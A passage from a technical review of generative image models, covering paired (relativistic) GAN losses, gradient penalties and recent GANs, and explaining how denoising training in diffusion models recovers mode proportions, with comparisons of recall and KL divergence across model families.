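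### Scoring each generated sample against a real one

In a standard GAN, the generator is trained to raise the scores of its own samples, regardless of the scores of real ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that this doesn't account for half of each batch being fake. If real and generated images look equally convincing, every image should therefore score ½, but a generator that improves enough can drive all the scores towards 1.

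Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed comparing the two kinds of sample directly. With C as the raw score, x_r as a real example and x_f as a generated one, the losses are

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(C(x_r)-C(x_f)\right)\right], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(C(x_f)-C(x_r)\right)\right]$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. The discriminator estimates the probability that the real example is more realistic than the generated one it is paired with. Replacing log σ with the identity function gives the Wasserstein loss, which still needs its limit on the slope.

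Sun and colleagues argued that pairing real and generated samples should reduce mode dropping. A standard discriminator separates the two groups with a single boundary. If the generated samples start on one side, the generator moves them just across the boundary, the discriminator shifts the boundary, and the samples can end up staying near the closest real example. With pairing, the discriminator judges each generated sample against the real example in its pair, even when that example is far away.

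With ten training examples and ten generated samples, there are ten billion ways to place every sample on some example. Only about 3.6 million of them use each example once, and their theorem about local minima shows that all the others are strict local minima of the standard loss. The paired loss has no such minima, and the theorem guarantees a path to the solution, but gradient descent may not follow it. The theorem also assumes fixed pairs, while training draws new pairs for every batch.

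To test whether training gets trapped in practice, Sun and colleagues trained small networks on 100 points in two clusters, centred at 0 and 4. The standard GAN collapsed onto the cluster at 0. At iteration 2,800 its discriminator gave scores of about ⅓ at 0 and 1 at 4, matching the optimal discriminator's scores when all generated samples are in one of two equal modes. The standard GAN eventually escaped. The paired GAN also collapsed but escaped after about 800 iterations, roughly three times as fast. Both escaped sooner with wider networks, which the theorem alone would not predict.

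Sun and colleagues expected the trap to be worse for unequal modes. In the units of their two-example case, the correct generator has a loss of −0.693. A generator that produces only the large mode of the 0.8/0.2 mixture has a loss of −0.618, compared with −0.477 for a collapsed generator when the modes are equal. Collapse therefore raises the loss nearly three times as much when the modes are equal. In their experiments on unbalanced clusters and an unbalanced version of MNIST, the standard GAN collapsed, while the paired GAN produced proportions similar to the data's. These are among the few tests of a training fix on modes with different weights.

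Pairing does not make the scores slope between modes either. If model B has the right shape within each mode, the best paired discriminator is flat within each mode too, which agrees with the plateaus in Sun and colleagues' analysis. The paired GANs in the unbalanced experiments must therefore have found the right shares while their samples were still spread out or their discriminators were imperfect.

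Results on natural images were less clear. Sun and colleagues found that pairing improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 49.1 to 33.8 for one network, but only from 28.1 to 27.2 with spectral normalisation. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that it improved FID from 40.6 to 36.6 with one discriminator update per step, but worsened it from 41.3 to 55.3 with five. On a set of 2,011 cat photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, some of the GANs in that study trained but showed significant mode collapse, so the final experiments at that size used packs of two images.

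### Penalties at real and generated points

Huang and colleagues proved that the paired loss on its own doesn't always converge under gradient descent. They added two penalties on the discriminator's slope:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

R₁ penalizes the discriminator's slope at real examples, and R₂ penalizes it at generated ones. When the generator matches the data, any remaining slope would push it away from the solution, and these penalties remove that slope. The WGAN-GP penalty doesn't, because its target is a slope of 1. Huang and colleagues proved that paired training with either R₁ or R₂ converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

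They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST with four versions of the loss:

| Loss | Combinations | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Standard, R₁ only | training diverged | – |

This is the clearest evidence that pairing itself affects mode dropping, because the first two rows used the same networks and penalties. With the penalties alone, the standard GAN trained stably but missed 307 of the combinations.

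The convergence proof applies only near the solution, so it doesn't rule out the failures with R₁ alone, the penalty used in the StyleGAN series. Training starts far from the solution, where a powerful discriminator can have gentle slopes at real examples and very steep ones at generated samples. In the failed runs, the slopes at generated samples exploded. Changing the penalty weight γ between 0.1 and 100 didn't help the runs with the paired loss.

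The two penalties, R₁ and R₂, may also help with flat scores. Earlier work had shown that, for the standard GAN, they approximate the effect of adding Gaussian noise to the real and generated samples. Noise widens the modes until they overlap, which gives the discriminator a slope between them. Huang and colleagues mention this connection but do not extend the proof to the paired loss.

The full model, R3GAN, combines the loss with a modern convolutional network. It reached all 1,000 combinations with a KL divergence of 0.029. On FFHQ, changing the loss improved FID only from 12.5 to 11.7. The new loss kept training stable enough to allow changes to the networks, which lowered FID further to 7.05.

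### What the StackedMNIST scores show

*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (Xiao, Kreis and Vahdat, 2021) presents a GAN that generates images in a few denoising steps, and collects published scores for earlier models. The table combines some of those scores with those from Huang and colleagues. The last column shows the lowest possible KL divergence for that number of combinations, which a model would reach if it produced them all equally often.

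| Model | Combinations | KL divergence | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEEGAN, in Huang and colleagues' table | 150 | 2.95 | 1.90 |
| VEEGAN, in Xiao and colleagues' table | 762 | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Inclusive GAN | 997 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0 |

Many of these GANs drop few modes but produce the rest in the wrong proportions. PacGAN misses only eight combinations, which could account for a KL divergence of 0.01, but its divergence is 0.28. A model would have about the same divergence if it produced half of the combinations 1.7 times as often as it should and the other half 0.3 times as often. WGAN-GP reaches more combinations than StyleGAN2 but has a higher divergence, so its proportions are further from equal. R3GAN's divergence of 0.029 is close to the 0.02 that a perfect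 generator would get by chance with 25,000 samples.

The same method can also have very different scores. VEEGAN has 150 combinations in one table and 762 in the other. PacGAN has 992 in this table, but Lin and colleagues reported 1,000 with a divergence of 0.06. A difference of fifty combinations between two methods therefore means little unless the same researchers trained both with the same networks. Welfert, Otstot and colleagues (2023) found in *(α_D, α_G)-GANs* that the number of modes that ordinary GANs cover on StackedMNIST also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

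Tuning can also account for many apparent improvements in image quality. Lucic and colleagues (2018) compared several GAN losses, including Wasserstein losses, with the same tuning budget for each. No loss consistently did better than the standard non-saturating GAN, a result that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites as a reason to doubt the benefit of new losses. The study shows that a better score from a new loss is weak evidence that it is better if the older loss had less tuning. It relied mainly on FID, which can hide a dropped mode, so it doesn't show that the losses cover modes equally well.

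By this standard, packing and pairing have the strongest support, because each was tested on the same networks with and without the change. For both, most of the controlled evidence on how samples are divided among modes comes from data with equally common modes.

### Large GANs in 2025 and 2026

Recall for natural images has risen in recent GANs. The table gives the scores reported for some of them.

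| Data | Older GAN | Newer GAN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN-XL: 0.47 | R3GAN: 0.57 |
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2: 0.43 | R3GAN: 0.49 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | BigGAN-deep: 0.48 | R3GAN: 0.59 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN-XL: 0.530 | GAT: 0.572 |

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) introduces GAT, a GAN whose two networks are both transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They work on compressed images, which a separate pretrained network converts back to pixels. GAT uses the paired loss with approximate versions of R₁ and R₂. These penalise changes in the discriminator's score when a small amount of noise is added to its input, which avoids computing the slope directly.

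Enlarging the networks alone did not work, because the early layers of the generator did almost nothing and larger models diverged at the learning rate that suited smaller ones. Hyun and colleagues therefore trained intermediate outputs of the generator as well as the final image. They added noise to each output, with more for earlier layers, and compared it with equally noisy real images, so that the early layers had to produce the coarse structure. They also lowered the learning rate in proportion to the width of the network.

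With these changes, the largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet after 60 passes through the data. Recall rose from 0.527 to 0.572 between passes 40 and 60, while precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, fell slightly. Enlarging the discriminator improved FID more than enlarging the generator. That fits the earlier evidence that small discriminators fail to detect low variety, although a better FID doesn't necessarily mean more variety.

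As with the earlier ImageNet GANs, labels set each class's share of the samples. The higher recall therefore mostly reflects variety within classes, and gives little evidence of whether the model would generate classes in the right proportions without labels.

In a second paper, *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) traced a further problem to the training of intermediate outputs. When the discriminator judges outputs at several resolutions separately, each one only has to resemble some real image at its own resolution. A small early output and the final output could therefore be convincing versions of different images, and the later layers would have to redo the work of the earlier ones. In a model trained this way, the difference between an early output and the final image was often more than 80% of the final image's magnitude.

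Hyun and colleagues' model, CAT, adds a penalty on the squared difference between each intermediate output and the final one, with less weight on the earliest outputs. In a mid-sized model, the penalty reduced these differences by 45% and improved FID from 2.34 to 1.93. The largest version generates images in a single step and reached an FID of 1.56 after 60 passes through the training data, using less than half of GAT's training computation. They did not report CAT's recall, so it is unclear whether its images are also more varied than GAT's.

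## How denoising training gives each mode its share

Most training changes for GANs are meant to give the generator information about missing modes. A diffusion model trains on the examples themselves, so it is unlikely to miss a mode. Whether it also gives each mode the right share depends on what the network learns at particular noise levels.

### The training loop

For each update, Ho and colleagues draw an example x₀, a step t and a noise sample ε at random, with each of the 1,000 steps equally likely. Averaged over these draws, the loss is

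$$L_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here ε_θ is the network, and the noise schedule sets ᾱ_t, which falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Dividing the noisy example by √ᾱ_t gives x₀ + σε, with σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, so step t amounts to adding noise of size σ to x₀. In this schedule σ rises from 0.01 to about 157, for pixel values between −1 and 1.

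If 20% of the examples belong to a secondary mode, about 20% of the draws come from that mode, at every noise level and throughout training. If the network denoises these examples badly, its large errors produce gradients. In a standard GAN, a mode that the generator never produces adds nothing to the generator's gradient. The denoising target is also fixed, with no second network changing it in response to the first, so denoising training has no equivalent of the cycling between modes that Metz and colleagues observed in GANs.

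Many examples could have produced a given noisy point x. The network minimizes squared error by predicting their average, with each example weighted by how likely it is to be the source. This average is D(x) = x + σ² × score, where σ is the noise level and the score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. Learning to remove noise is therefore the same task as learning the score at each noise level.

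### From squared error to forward KL

Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, connected this task to forward KL. They treat noising as a continuous process that runs from time 0, where the data are clean, to time T. With a particular weighting of the errors,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\|\text{model}) \le \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T g(t)^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-s_\theta(x,t)\|^2\right]dt + \mathrm{KL}(p_T\|\pi)$$

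In this formula, p_t is the density of the noisy data at time t, s_θ is the network's estimate of the score, and g(t) controls how fast the process adds noise. The last term measures how far the fully noised data are from π, the pure noise that sampling starts from.

The proof compares the distribution of paths from examples to noise with the distribution of paths from noise to generated samples. The KL divergence between the two is the sum of the mismatch at the noisy end and the score errors accumulated along the way. Keeping only the clean end of each path can't increase the divergence, so the KL divergence between the data and the samples is at most this sum.

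If the right-hand side is finite, the model can't give any mode zero weight. If it is also small, the model's proportions must be close to the data's. For example, if it is 0.1 nats and a secondary mode holds 20% of the data, the model's share for that mode must lie between about 6.5% and 41%.

Image models don't come near that precision. Ho and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model on a bound of this kind and another on the simple loss. The bounds on their code lengths, the number of bits needed to store an image using the model, were 3.70 and 3.75 bits per colour value. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 154 bits, or 106 nats. Cutting a mode's share from 20% to one in a million adds only 2.26 nats to the average code length, or about 0.001 bits per value. Most of the code length describes details that people can't see, according to Ho and colleagues. A good likelihood on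 images is therefore weak evidence that the mode shares are right, even though the underlying divergence is infinite for a dropped mode.

The guarantee also covers only samplers that add fresh noise during denoising. Diffusion models can instead generate images by following a deterministic equation. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* that matching the score is not enough to maximise the likelihood of that version. They bounded this likelihood by also controlling errors in the score's first and second derivatives.

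### The weighting used in practice

The bound multiplies the squared error at step t by β_t/(2(1 − β_t)(1 − ᾱ_t)), where β_t is the variance of the noise added at that step. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this weight is about 0.5 at the first step, 0.005 at step 300 and 0.01 at the last. The simple loss replaces all these weights with 1, so it puts much more emphasis on moderate and heavy noise than the bound does. *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022) writes this change as a multiplier on the terms of the bound. The multiplier is about 1 at the first step and 99 at step 300.

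Ho and colleagues preferred the simplified loss because it produced better images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered FID from 13.51 to 3.17, while code length increased slightly. Song and colleagues later found that the weighting derived from their likelihood bound consistently improved likelihood and made FID only slightly worse.

The change weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. Every noise level keeps a positive weight, so a network that could represent any function would still have its lowest loss at the true scores. The error under the simple loss also still bounds the forward KL, because no discarded weight exceeds about ½. But this bound can be around a hundred times looser than the original, since the weights at most steps are about 0.01 or less.

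Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed more generally that all the common diffusion losses are weighted combinations of likelihood bounds, one for each noise level. If the weighting is monotonic, as it is in several leading models, the loss equals the likelihood bound for training data with Gaussian noise added. Adding noise doesn't change the mixture weights, so such a loss still has its minimum at the right proportions. The noise does, however, make the penalty for a dropped mode finite. For two modes at −1 and 1 with weights 0.2 and 0.8 and added noise of standard deviation 0.1, a model without the smaller mode has a forward KL of about 39.5 nats.

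### Scores that barely depend on the weights

These bounds limit the effect of score errors, but they don't explain how a network could learn the proportions from scores. Changing the weight of an isolated mode multiplies the density there by a constant, which doesn't affect the score because the score is the gradient of the log density. The large mode of the 0.8/0.2 mixture has the same score whether its weight is 0.8 or 0.5, much as the ideal GAN discriminator is flat inside each mode.

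Score matching, an older method, fits a model's score to that of clean data. If the data consist of two separate pieces, any reweighting of the pieces fits equally well, as Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities*. They worked around this by finding the pieces with a clustering algorithm, fitting a model to each and weighting each model by the number of examples in its piece.

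Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, measured the effect with the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between two scores. For data split evenly between two distant Gaussians, a model that gave one of them a weight of 0.001 had a divergence of only 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. They also proved that the divergence tends to zero as the Gaussians separate, whatever the weights. The divergence is also near zero when the model contains an extra mode far from any data.

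In these examples the modes still overlap slightly, so the score carries a tiny signal about their weights. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang et al., 2022) shows that this signal vanishes if a region of zero density separates the modes. The Fisher divergence between two different distributions can then be zero, and score matching could not recover the weights even from unlimited clean data.

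### The best denoiser for two modes

Noise fills the gap. Suppose the data consist of two points on a line, with 80% of the examples at +m and 20% at −m, and training adds noise of size σ. Before looking at a noisy value x, the odds that it came from +m are 4 to 1. Seeing x multiplies those odds by exp(2mx/σ²). The average of +m and −m under the combined odds is

$$D(x) = m\tanh\left(\frac{mx}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln 4\right)$$

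which is also what the score formula of Wenliang and Kanagawa gives. The function rises from −m to +m, and passes zero where the two sources are equally likely:

$$x^* = -\frac{\sigma^2\ln 4}{2m}$$

The mode weights affect the denoiser only through the term ½ ln 4, which shifts the point where the denoiser switches between modes away from zero. The network therefore has to learn the location of this point to learn the proportions.

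With m = 1 and σ = 1, the switching point is −0.69, where the density of the noisy data is nearly half its peak. With σ = 0.1, it is −0.007, about ten standard deviations from either mode, and no training run would ever include an example there. A network could switch at −0.007, 0 or −0.05 with the same training loss.

The table compares two networks with the best network for m = 1. The first follows model A, which drops the secondary mode, so its answer is always +1. The second follows model B, which gives the modes equal weight, so its answer switches at zero. The last two columns give the extra squared error in predicting the noise.

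| Noise σ | Correct switching point | Extra loss, model A | Extra loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.007 | 80 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.2 | −0.03 | 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | 3.0 | 0.064 |
| 1 | −0.69 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −2.8 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| 5 | −17 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

At low noise, ignoring the secondary mode produces a very large loss, because the network sends every example near −1 to the wrong side. Giving that mode the wrong share has no measurable effect on the loss at this noise level. The loss becomes sensitive to the modes' proportions at intermediate noise, when σ is comparable to half the distance between the modes, and this sensitivity fades again when the noise hides almost everything.

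Forward KL can also be calculated from the columns. Song and colleagues proved that their bound becomes an equality when the network's output is the exact score of some noised distribution, as it is for model B. In this example, forward KL is the area under the extra loss plotted against ln σ. For model B the area is 0.193, the same value calculated earlier from the weights, and about 73% of it comes from σ between 0.5 and 2. For model A, the extra loss keeps growing as σ shrinks, so the area is infinite.

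Model A is an extreme case, though. Suppose a network denoises correctly near −1 but places its switching point as if that mode had a weight of one in a million. At σ = 0.1 the network's extra loss is practically zero, because the misplaced switch still lies in the empty gap. Only the errors at intermediate noise, where the network's loss is close to model A's, can correct the switching point. So although low-noise training is enough to show that a mode exists, the network learns how common the mode is from training at intermediate noise.

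In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, about a quarter of the 1,000 steps have σ between 0.5 and 2. But images are much further apart than 2. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.5 in every colour value are about 28 apart, so m is half that, about 14, and the informative range moves to σ between 7 and 28, which covers about 190 steps. A schedule that stopped at σ = 1 would give the network almost no information about how common each of the two images is.

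The same calculation shows when the modes separate during sampling. The score of the noisy data is zero where the denoiser returns its own input. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the peaks and any trough between them are therefore the solutions of x = m tanh(mx/σ² + ½ ln 4). The equation for magnetisation in the simplest models of a magnet has the same form, with temperature in place of noise and an external field in place of unequal weights. With equal weights, there is one peak while σ is larger than m and two once it is smaller. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and m = 1, the second peak appears only when σ drops below about 0.67.

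Biroli and colleagues, and separately Raya and Ambrogioni, observed a phase transition of this kind in diffusion models at intermediate noise and linked it to the emergence of separate modes. A sample can still end up in either mode at noise levels well above the transition, but is very unlikely to move from one to the other at levels well below it. An error in the score around the transition can therefore change the share of samples that reach each mode, and accurate scores at lower noise won't correct this.

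### How the noise schedule affects accuracy

Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, turned this mechanism into a number. Let γ* be the true weight of one of two modes and γ the weight in a model that is otherwise correct. Their sensitivity index is

$$L(\gamma^*) = \inf_{\gamma}\;\frac{\ell_{\text{DSM}}\left(p^{(\gamma)},p^{(\gamma^*)}\right)}{(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2}$$

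where ℓ_DSM is the squared score error between the two mixtures, averaged over all noise levels. It follows that the squared error in the weight is at most the loss divided by L. A large index means that a small loss guarantees an accurate weight. With a small index, a network could have almost the same loss and a very wrong weight.

For two Gaussians 9 standard deviations apart, the calculated index is at least 0.37 for every true weight, in any number of dimensions. The weight can then be wrong by at most 0.16 if the score error is 0.01, and by at most 0.05 if it is 0.001. Without added noise, the corresponding guarantee would be useless at that distance.

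They also proved that the index can't vanish. Take two Gaussians with unit variance in every direction and centres a distance d apart, and a linear schedule β_t = β₁t that leaves a fraction α₁ of the signal's variance at the end. For any candidate weight γ between a and 1 − a,

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{DSM}}}{(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2} > C(k)\,\frac{\Phi(-d\sqrt{\alpha_1})}{\beta_1\,\gamma^*(1-\gamma^*)}, \qquad C(k)=\frac{1}{7}\,e^{-k(k+1)/4}\left(\sqrt{16+k^2}-k\right)$$

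with k = |ln((1 − a)/a)| + |ln((1 − γ*)/γ*)|, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

The distance between the modes appears only inside Φ, multiplied by √α₁. If the schedule ends with enough noise, that product is close to zero, the Φ term is close to ½, and the distance has almost no effect. If too much signal remains, the Φ term shrinks towards zero.

The bound is loose. For a true weight of 0.2, candidates between 0.2 and 0.8, a distance of 9 and β₁ = 20, it guarantees an index of about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of the calculated value. The proof also weights all noise levels equally, while the loss is defined with less weight on low noise. The bound is more useful for explaining why the distance stops mattering than for predicting the error.

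A second theorem covers two modes of any shape. Under certain conditions, an estimator that uses a noisy copy of the score at an intermediate noise level recovers the weight more accurately than any estimator that uses only the score of the clean data. Adding noise doesn't create information, and noisy samples carry less information about the weights than clean ones. But the score loses most of that information when the modes are far apart, and less once they overlap.

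Dennehy and colleagues then tested a trained network on handwritten digits. They used only ones and eights, with ones making up 40%, and compressed each image to 12 numbers. They generated samples in 100 steps with the usual linear schedule and counted the digits with a classifier. The estimated share of ones had a relative error of at most 1%.

The next experiment kept the network and changed only the sampling schedule, so that it passed quickly through the noise levels that carry information about the weights. This cut the sensitivity index tenfold. The relative error rose to 31%, or about 12 percentage points, although the digits looked as good as before. A similar test on Gaussians used the exact score in place of a network. The estimated weight became less accurate as the index fell, while the centres and shapes of the modes remained accurate.

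The errors in these tests came from taking too few sampling steps in the critical range, since the network never changed and the Gaussian test had no network. They are evidence that the proportions depend on intermediate noise, but little evidence of what a network would learn from an unfavourable training schedule. The tests also involved only two modes, both common. Calculating the index requires the true weight and the true score, so on real images researchers have to substitute other trained models for them.

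*When Scores Learn Geometry* helps explain why the digits still looked good. It shows that at very low noise, scores contain far more information about the surface on which the data lie than about how the data are distributed along it. The gap grows in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the noise level, so reducing the noise tenfold widens it a hundredfold. A sampler can therefore make every image plausible and still produce some kinds far too often.

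### Repairing the blindness

Several studies have tested whether combining noise levels recovers the information about mode weights that a single level loses. In *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation*, Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer (2026) estimated the weight of one of two Gaussians with known centres. Their error bound for plain score matching gets worse as the Gaussians move apart, but their bound for the diffusion loss does not, provided the noising process runs for long enough. The two differ because the plain score matching loss is almost flat across candidate weights, while the diffusion loss has a clear minimum, like that of maximum likelihood.

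Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, dropped the assumption that the positions are known. In their problem, each observation follows one of two opposite linear trends, and both the trends and their weights are unknown. If the last noise level leaves almost no signal, combining all noise levels gives estimates that become as precise as those of maximum likelihood as the data grow. At any single noise level, the gradient for the weights still disappears when the trends are far enough apart, so no fixed amount of noise works for every data set.

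Both results are for models with a few parameters, one of which is the weight. An image network has no such parameter and has to represent the switching point at every noise level, so the theorems don't guarantee that it will learn the weights as efficiently.

An energy-based model, which learns the density up to a constant factor, may have to represent the clean data alone, in which case it can't rely on a range of noise levels. One method adds noise to the training data and gradually reduces the noise to zero, but Zhang and colleagues showed that the blindness returns as the noise disappears. Their alternative mixes the data and the model with a broad Gaussian that covers the gap between modes, matches the scores of the two mixtures and then subtracts the Gaussian. On four Gaussians with weights from 0.1 to 0.4, this reduced forward KL from 3.52 to 0.17.

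OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, added a second loss for models that learn an energy at every noise level. It trains the model to identify which noise level a sample came from, using the model's own densities. In the example with modes at ±1, if σ = 0.1 and σ = 5 are equally likely beforehand, a sample at −1 has a 91% chance of having come from σ = 0.1 under the correct weights. A model with equal weights overstates the low-noise density at −1 and puts the chance at 96%. This error now changes the loss, even though the low-noise score is almost the same with either set of weights. OuYang and colleagues proved that the combined loss has the true densities as its only minimum.

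They describe energies trained on scores alone as insensitive to the proportions. This is compatible with the accurate samples of Dennehy and colleagues because the two findings concern different uses of a model. A sampler passes through intermediate noise, where the modes get their shares, so at low noise it needs only the local score. Comparing the probabilities of two distant modes directly from the low-noise energy skips that intermediate step. A diffusion model can therefore generate modes in the right proportions even when its low-noise energy implies the wrong ones.

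## GANs and diffusion models trained on the same data

Denoising training should rarely drop a mode, but it can still produce modes in the wrong proportions. Comparing it with GANs on this point requires training both kinds of model on the same data, ideally with everything else equal. The most closely matched comparisons use small artificial data sets. Comparisons on photographs mostly involve finished models from different laboratories, with different sizes, training budgets and amounts of tuning.

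### Small tests with similar networks

Salmona and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a diffusion model on their GAN's training data, 50,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussians centred at −10 and 10. The GAN's generator and the VAE's decoder each had 33,537 parameters, and the diffusion network had 34,665. All three models trained for 400 passes through the data with the same batch size, optimiser and learning rate.

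The VAE put many of its samples in the gap between the modes. The GAN put few there but left out parts of the data. The diffusion model had neither fault. A single-pass generator has to be very steep to put few samples in such a gap, but the diffusion network put fewer there than the GAN's generator did, with a gentler slope.

The two models were not fully matched. The GAN also had a discriminator with about 165,000 parameters, so its two networks together were almost six times the size of the diffusion network. But the diffusion model ran its network 1,000 times to produce each number, while the generator ran once. The shared learning rate may also suit one method better than the other.

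In the next test, Salmona and colleagues made 10,000 noisy copies each of one image of a 3 and one image of a 7, which gave two equal Gaussian modes in 784 dimensions. The GAN's generator had 1.71 million parameters and the diffusion network had 1.61 million, but their designs differed. The researchers also tuned the GAN separately, replacing its discriminator when it and the generator seemed unbalanced.

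Neither the GAN nor the VAE generated proper noisy versions of the two pictures. The diffusion model did, and it kept the two digits distinct, but it produced them in the wrong proportions. On all the real 3s and 7s in MNIST, which are almost equally common, the diffusion model again recovered the structure of both digits but not their proportions, while the GAN produced both digits with too little variety. All three models did better on the real digits than on the noisy copies, probably because the real digits are less separated.

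Salmona and colleagues attributed the wrong proportions to the blindness that Wenliang and Kanagawa described. Adding noise may not have fixed the problem here because the noise was too weak. A network learns the proportions of two modes from noise comparable to half the distance between them. Two digit images are typically about 10 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the useful noise level is around 5. The diffusion model followed a 2019 design by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon that used ten noise levels, up to a maximum of 1. If Salmona and colleagues kept that maximum, noisy versions of the two digits almost never overlapped in training, and each digit's share of the samples depended mostly on where sampling started.

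A result on StackedMNIST shows the same fault more clearly. In the scores collected by Xiao and colleagues, a model that combines score matching with an adversarial loss produced all 1,000 digit combinations, while StyleGAN2 missed 60. But the combined model's KL divergence was 1.49, against 0.42 for StyleGAN2. A model that produced only 225 combinations, all equally often, would also have a divergence of 1.49. Because of the adversarial loss, this is not a pure test of diffusion, but it shows that a model can reach every mode and still have far worse proportions than a GAN.

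### Four model families and a rarer digit

For a post on the blog kvfrans, Kevin Frans built a data set with modes of unequal weight, a feature most GAN tests lack. It contains six digit images: two kinds of 0, a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4. The 3 appears half as often as each of the first four images (about 10.5% of the data), and the 4 appears a quarter as often (about 5.3%). Colour adds more modes, since a third of the digits are pure green and the rest have a random shade between red and blue.

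Frans trained a VAE, a GAN, a model that draws images pixel by pixel, and a diffusion model, using the same small network design as far as the methods allowed. As a control, a network of that design easily learned to draw each image from its label and colour, so the design was large enough to represent every digit.

| Model | Proportions | Individual images |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | Surprisingly close to the data | Larger errors on the rarer digits |
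| GAN | Only 2s in one run, only 0s in another | – |
| GAN with minibatch discrimination | Better | Worse than without it |
| Pixel by pixel | Quite wrong | Digits lose their shape |
| Diffusion | All modes present, less accurate than the VAE | Red and blue pixels mixed in one digit |

The plain GAN lost the rare digits and almost everything else, so its failure was not specific to small modes. The diffusion model kept the 4 as well as the common digits. Its largest errors were in colour. It seemed unable to produce consistently red or blue digits, and gave pixels of the same digit different colours when they should have shared one shade.

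The VAE also reproduced the proportions accurately, so this ability is not unique to diffusion models. VAEs also train on every example directly, with a bound on the likelihood as their loss. Frans's test was informal, though, and used very small networks. Metz and colleagues had to shrink their GANs before any modes went missing on StackedMNIST, so a larger GAN might have covered all the modes in Frans's data too.

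### Recall on CIFAR-10

On natural images, the usual evidence is recall. The scores that Xiao and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 include these:

| Model | Family | Recall | FID | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 0.41 | 8.32 | 1 |
| StyleGAN2 with DiffAugment | GAN | 0.42 | 5.79 | 1 |
| StyleGAN2 with ADA | GAN | 0.49 | 2.92 | 1 |
| DDPM, the model of Ho and colleagues | Diffusion | 0.57 | 3.21 | 1,000 |
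| Score SDE, a continuous-time version | Diffusion | 0.59 | 2.41 | 2,000 |
| LSGM, which works on compressed images | Diffusion | 0.61 | 2.10 | 147 |

All of these models learned from the same images without labels, so none of them uses guidance. They are not otherwise matched, since they come from different papers and differ in size, design and training time. DiffAugment and ADA alter the images that the discriminator receives, to keep it from memorising a small training set. Generating 100 images took 0.04 seconds with StyleGAN2 and about 80 seconds with DDPM.

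StyleGAN2 with ADA has a better FID than DDPM but a recall 0.08 lower, so FID alone would not show the difference in coverage. Fewer sampling steps reduce but do not eliminate the diffusion models' advantage in recall. DDIM, a faster sampler, reached a recall of 0.53 with 50 steps.

Later GANs have closed most of this gap. R3GAN's recall of 0.57 on CIFAR-10 equals DDPM's. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) also reports that R3GAN's recall on ImageNet is 0.63 at 32 × 32 pixels, comparable to that of the diffusion model ADM, and 0.59 at 64 × 64, where many diffusion models reach about 0.63. Adversarial training therefore does not always produce recall as low as StyleGAN2's.

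### Recall on ImageNet, with and without guidance

Guidance complicates the comparison on ImageNet. In its most common form, the network predicts the noise once with the class label and once without it, and the sampler extrapolates from the unlabelled prediction past the labelled one. A guidance scale of 1 means no guidance. Most of the numbers below, for 256 × 256 pixel images, come from *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), which introduced the diffusion model DiT.

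| Model | Family | Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | None | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | Classifier, in training | 2.30 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
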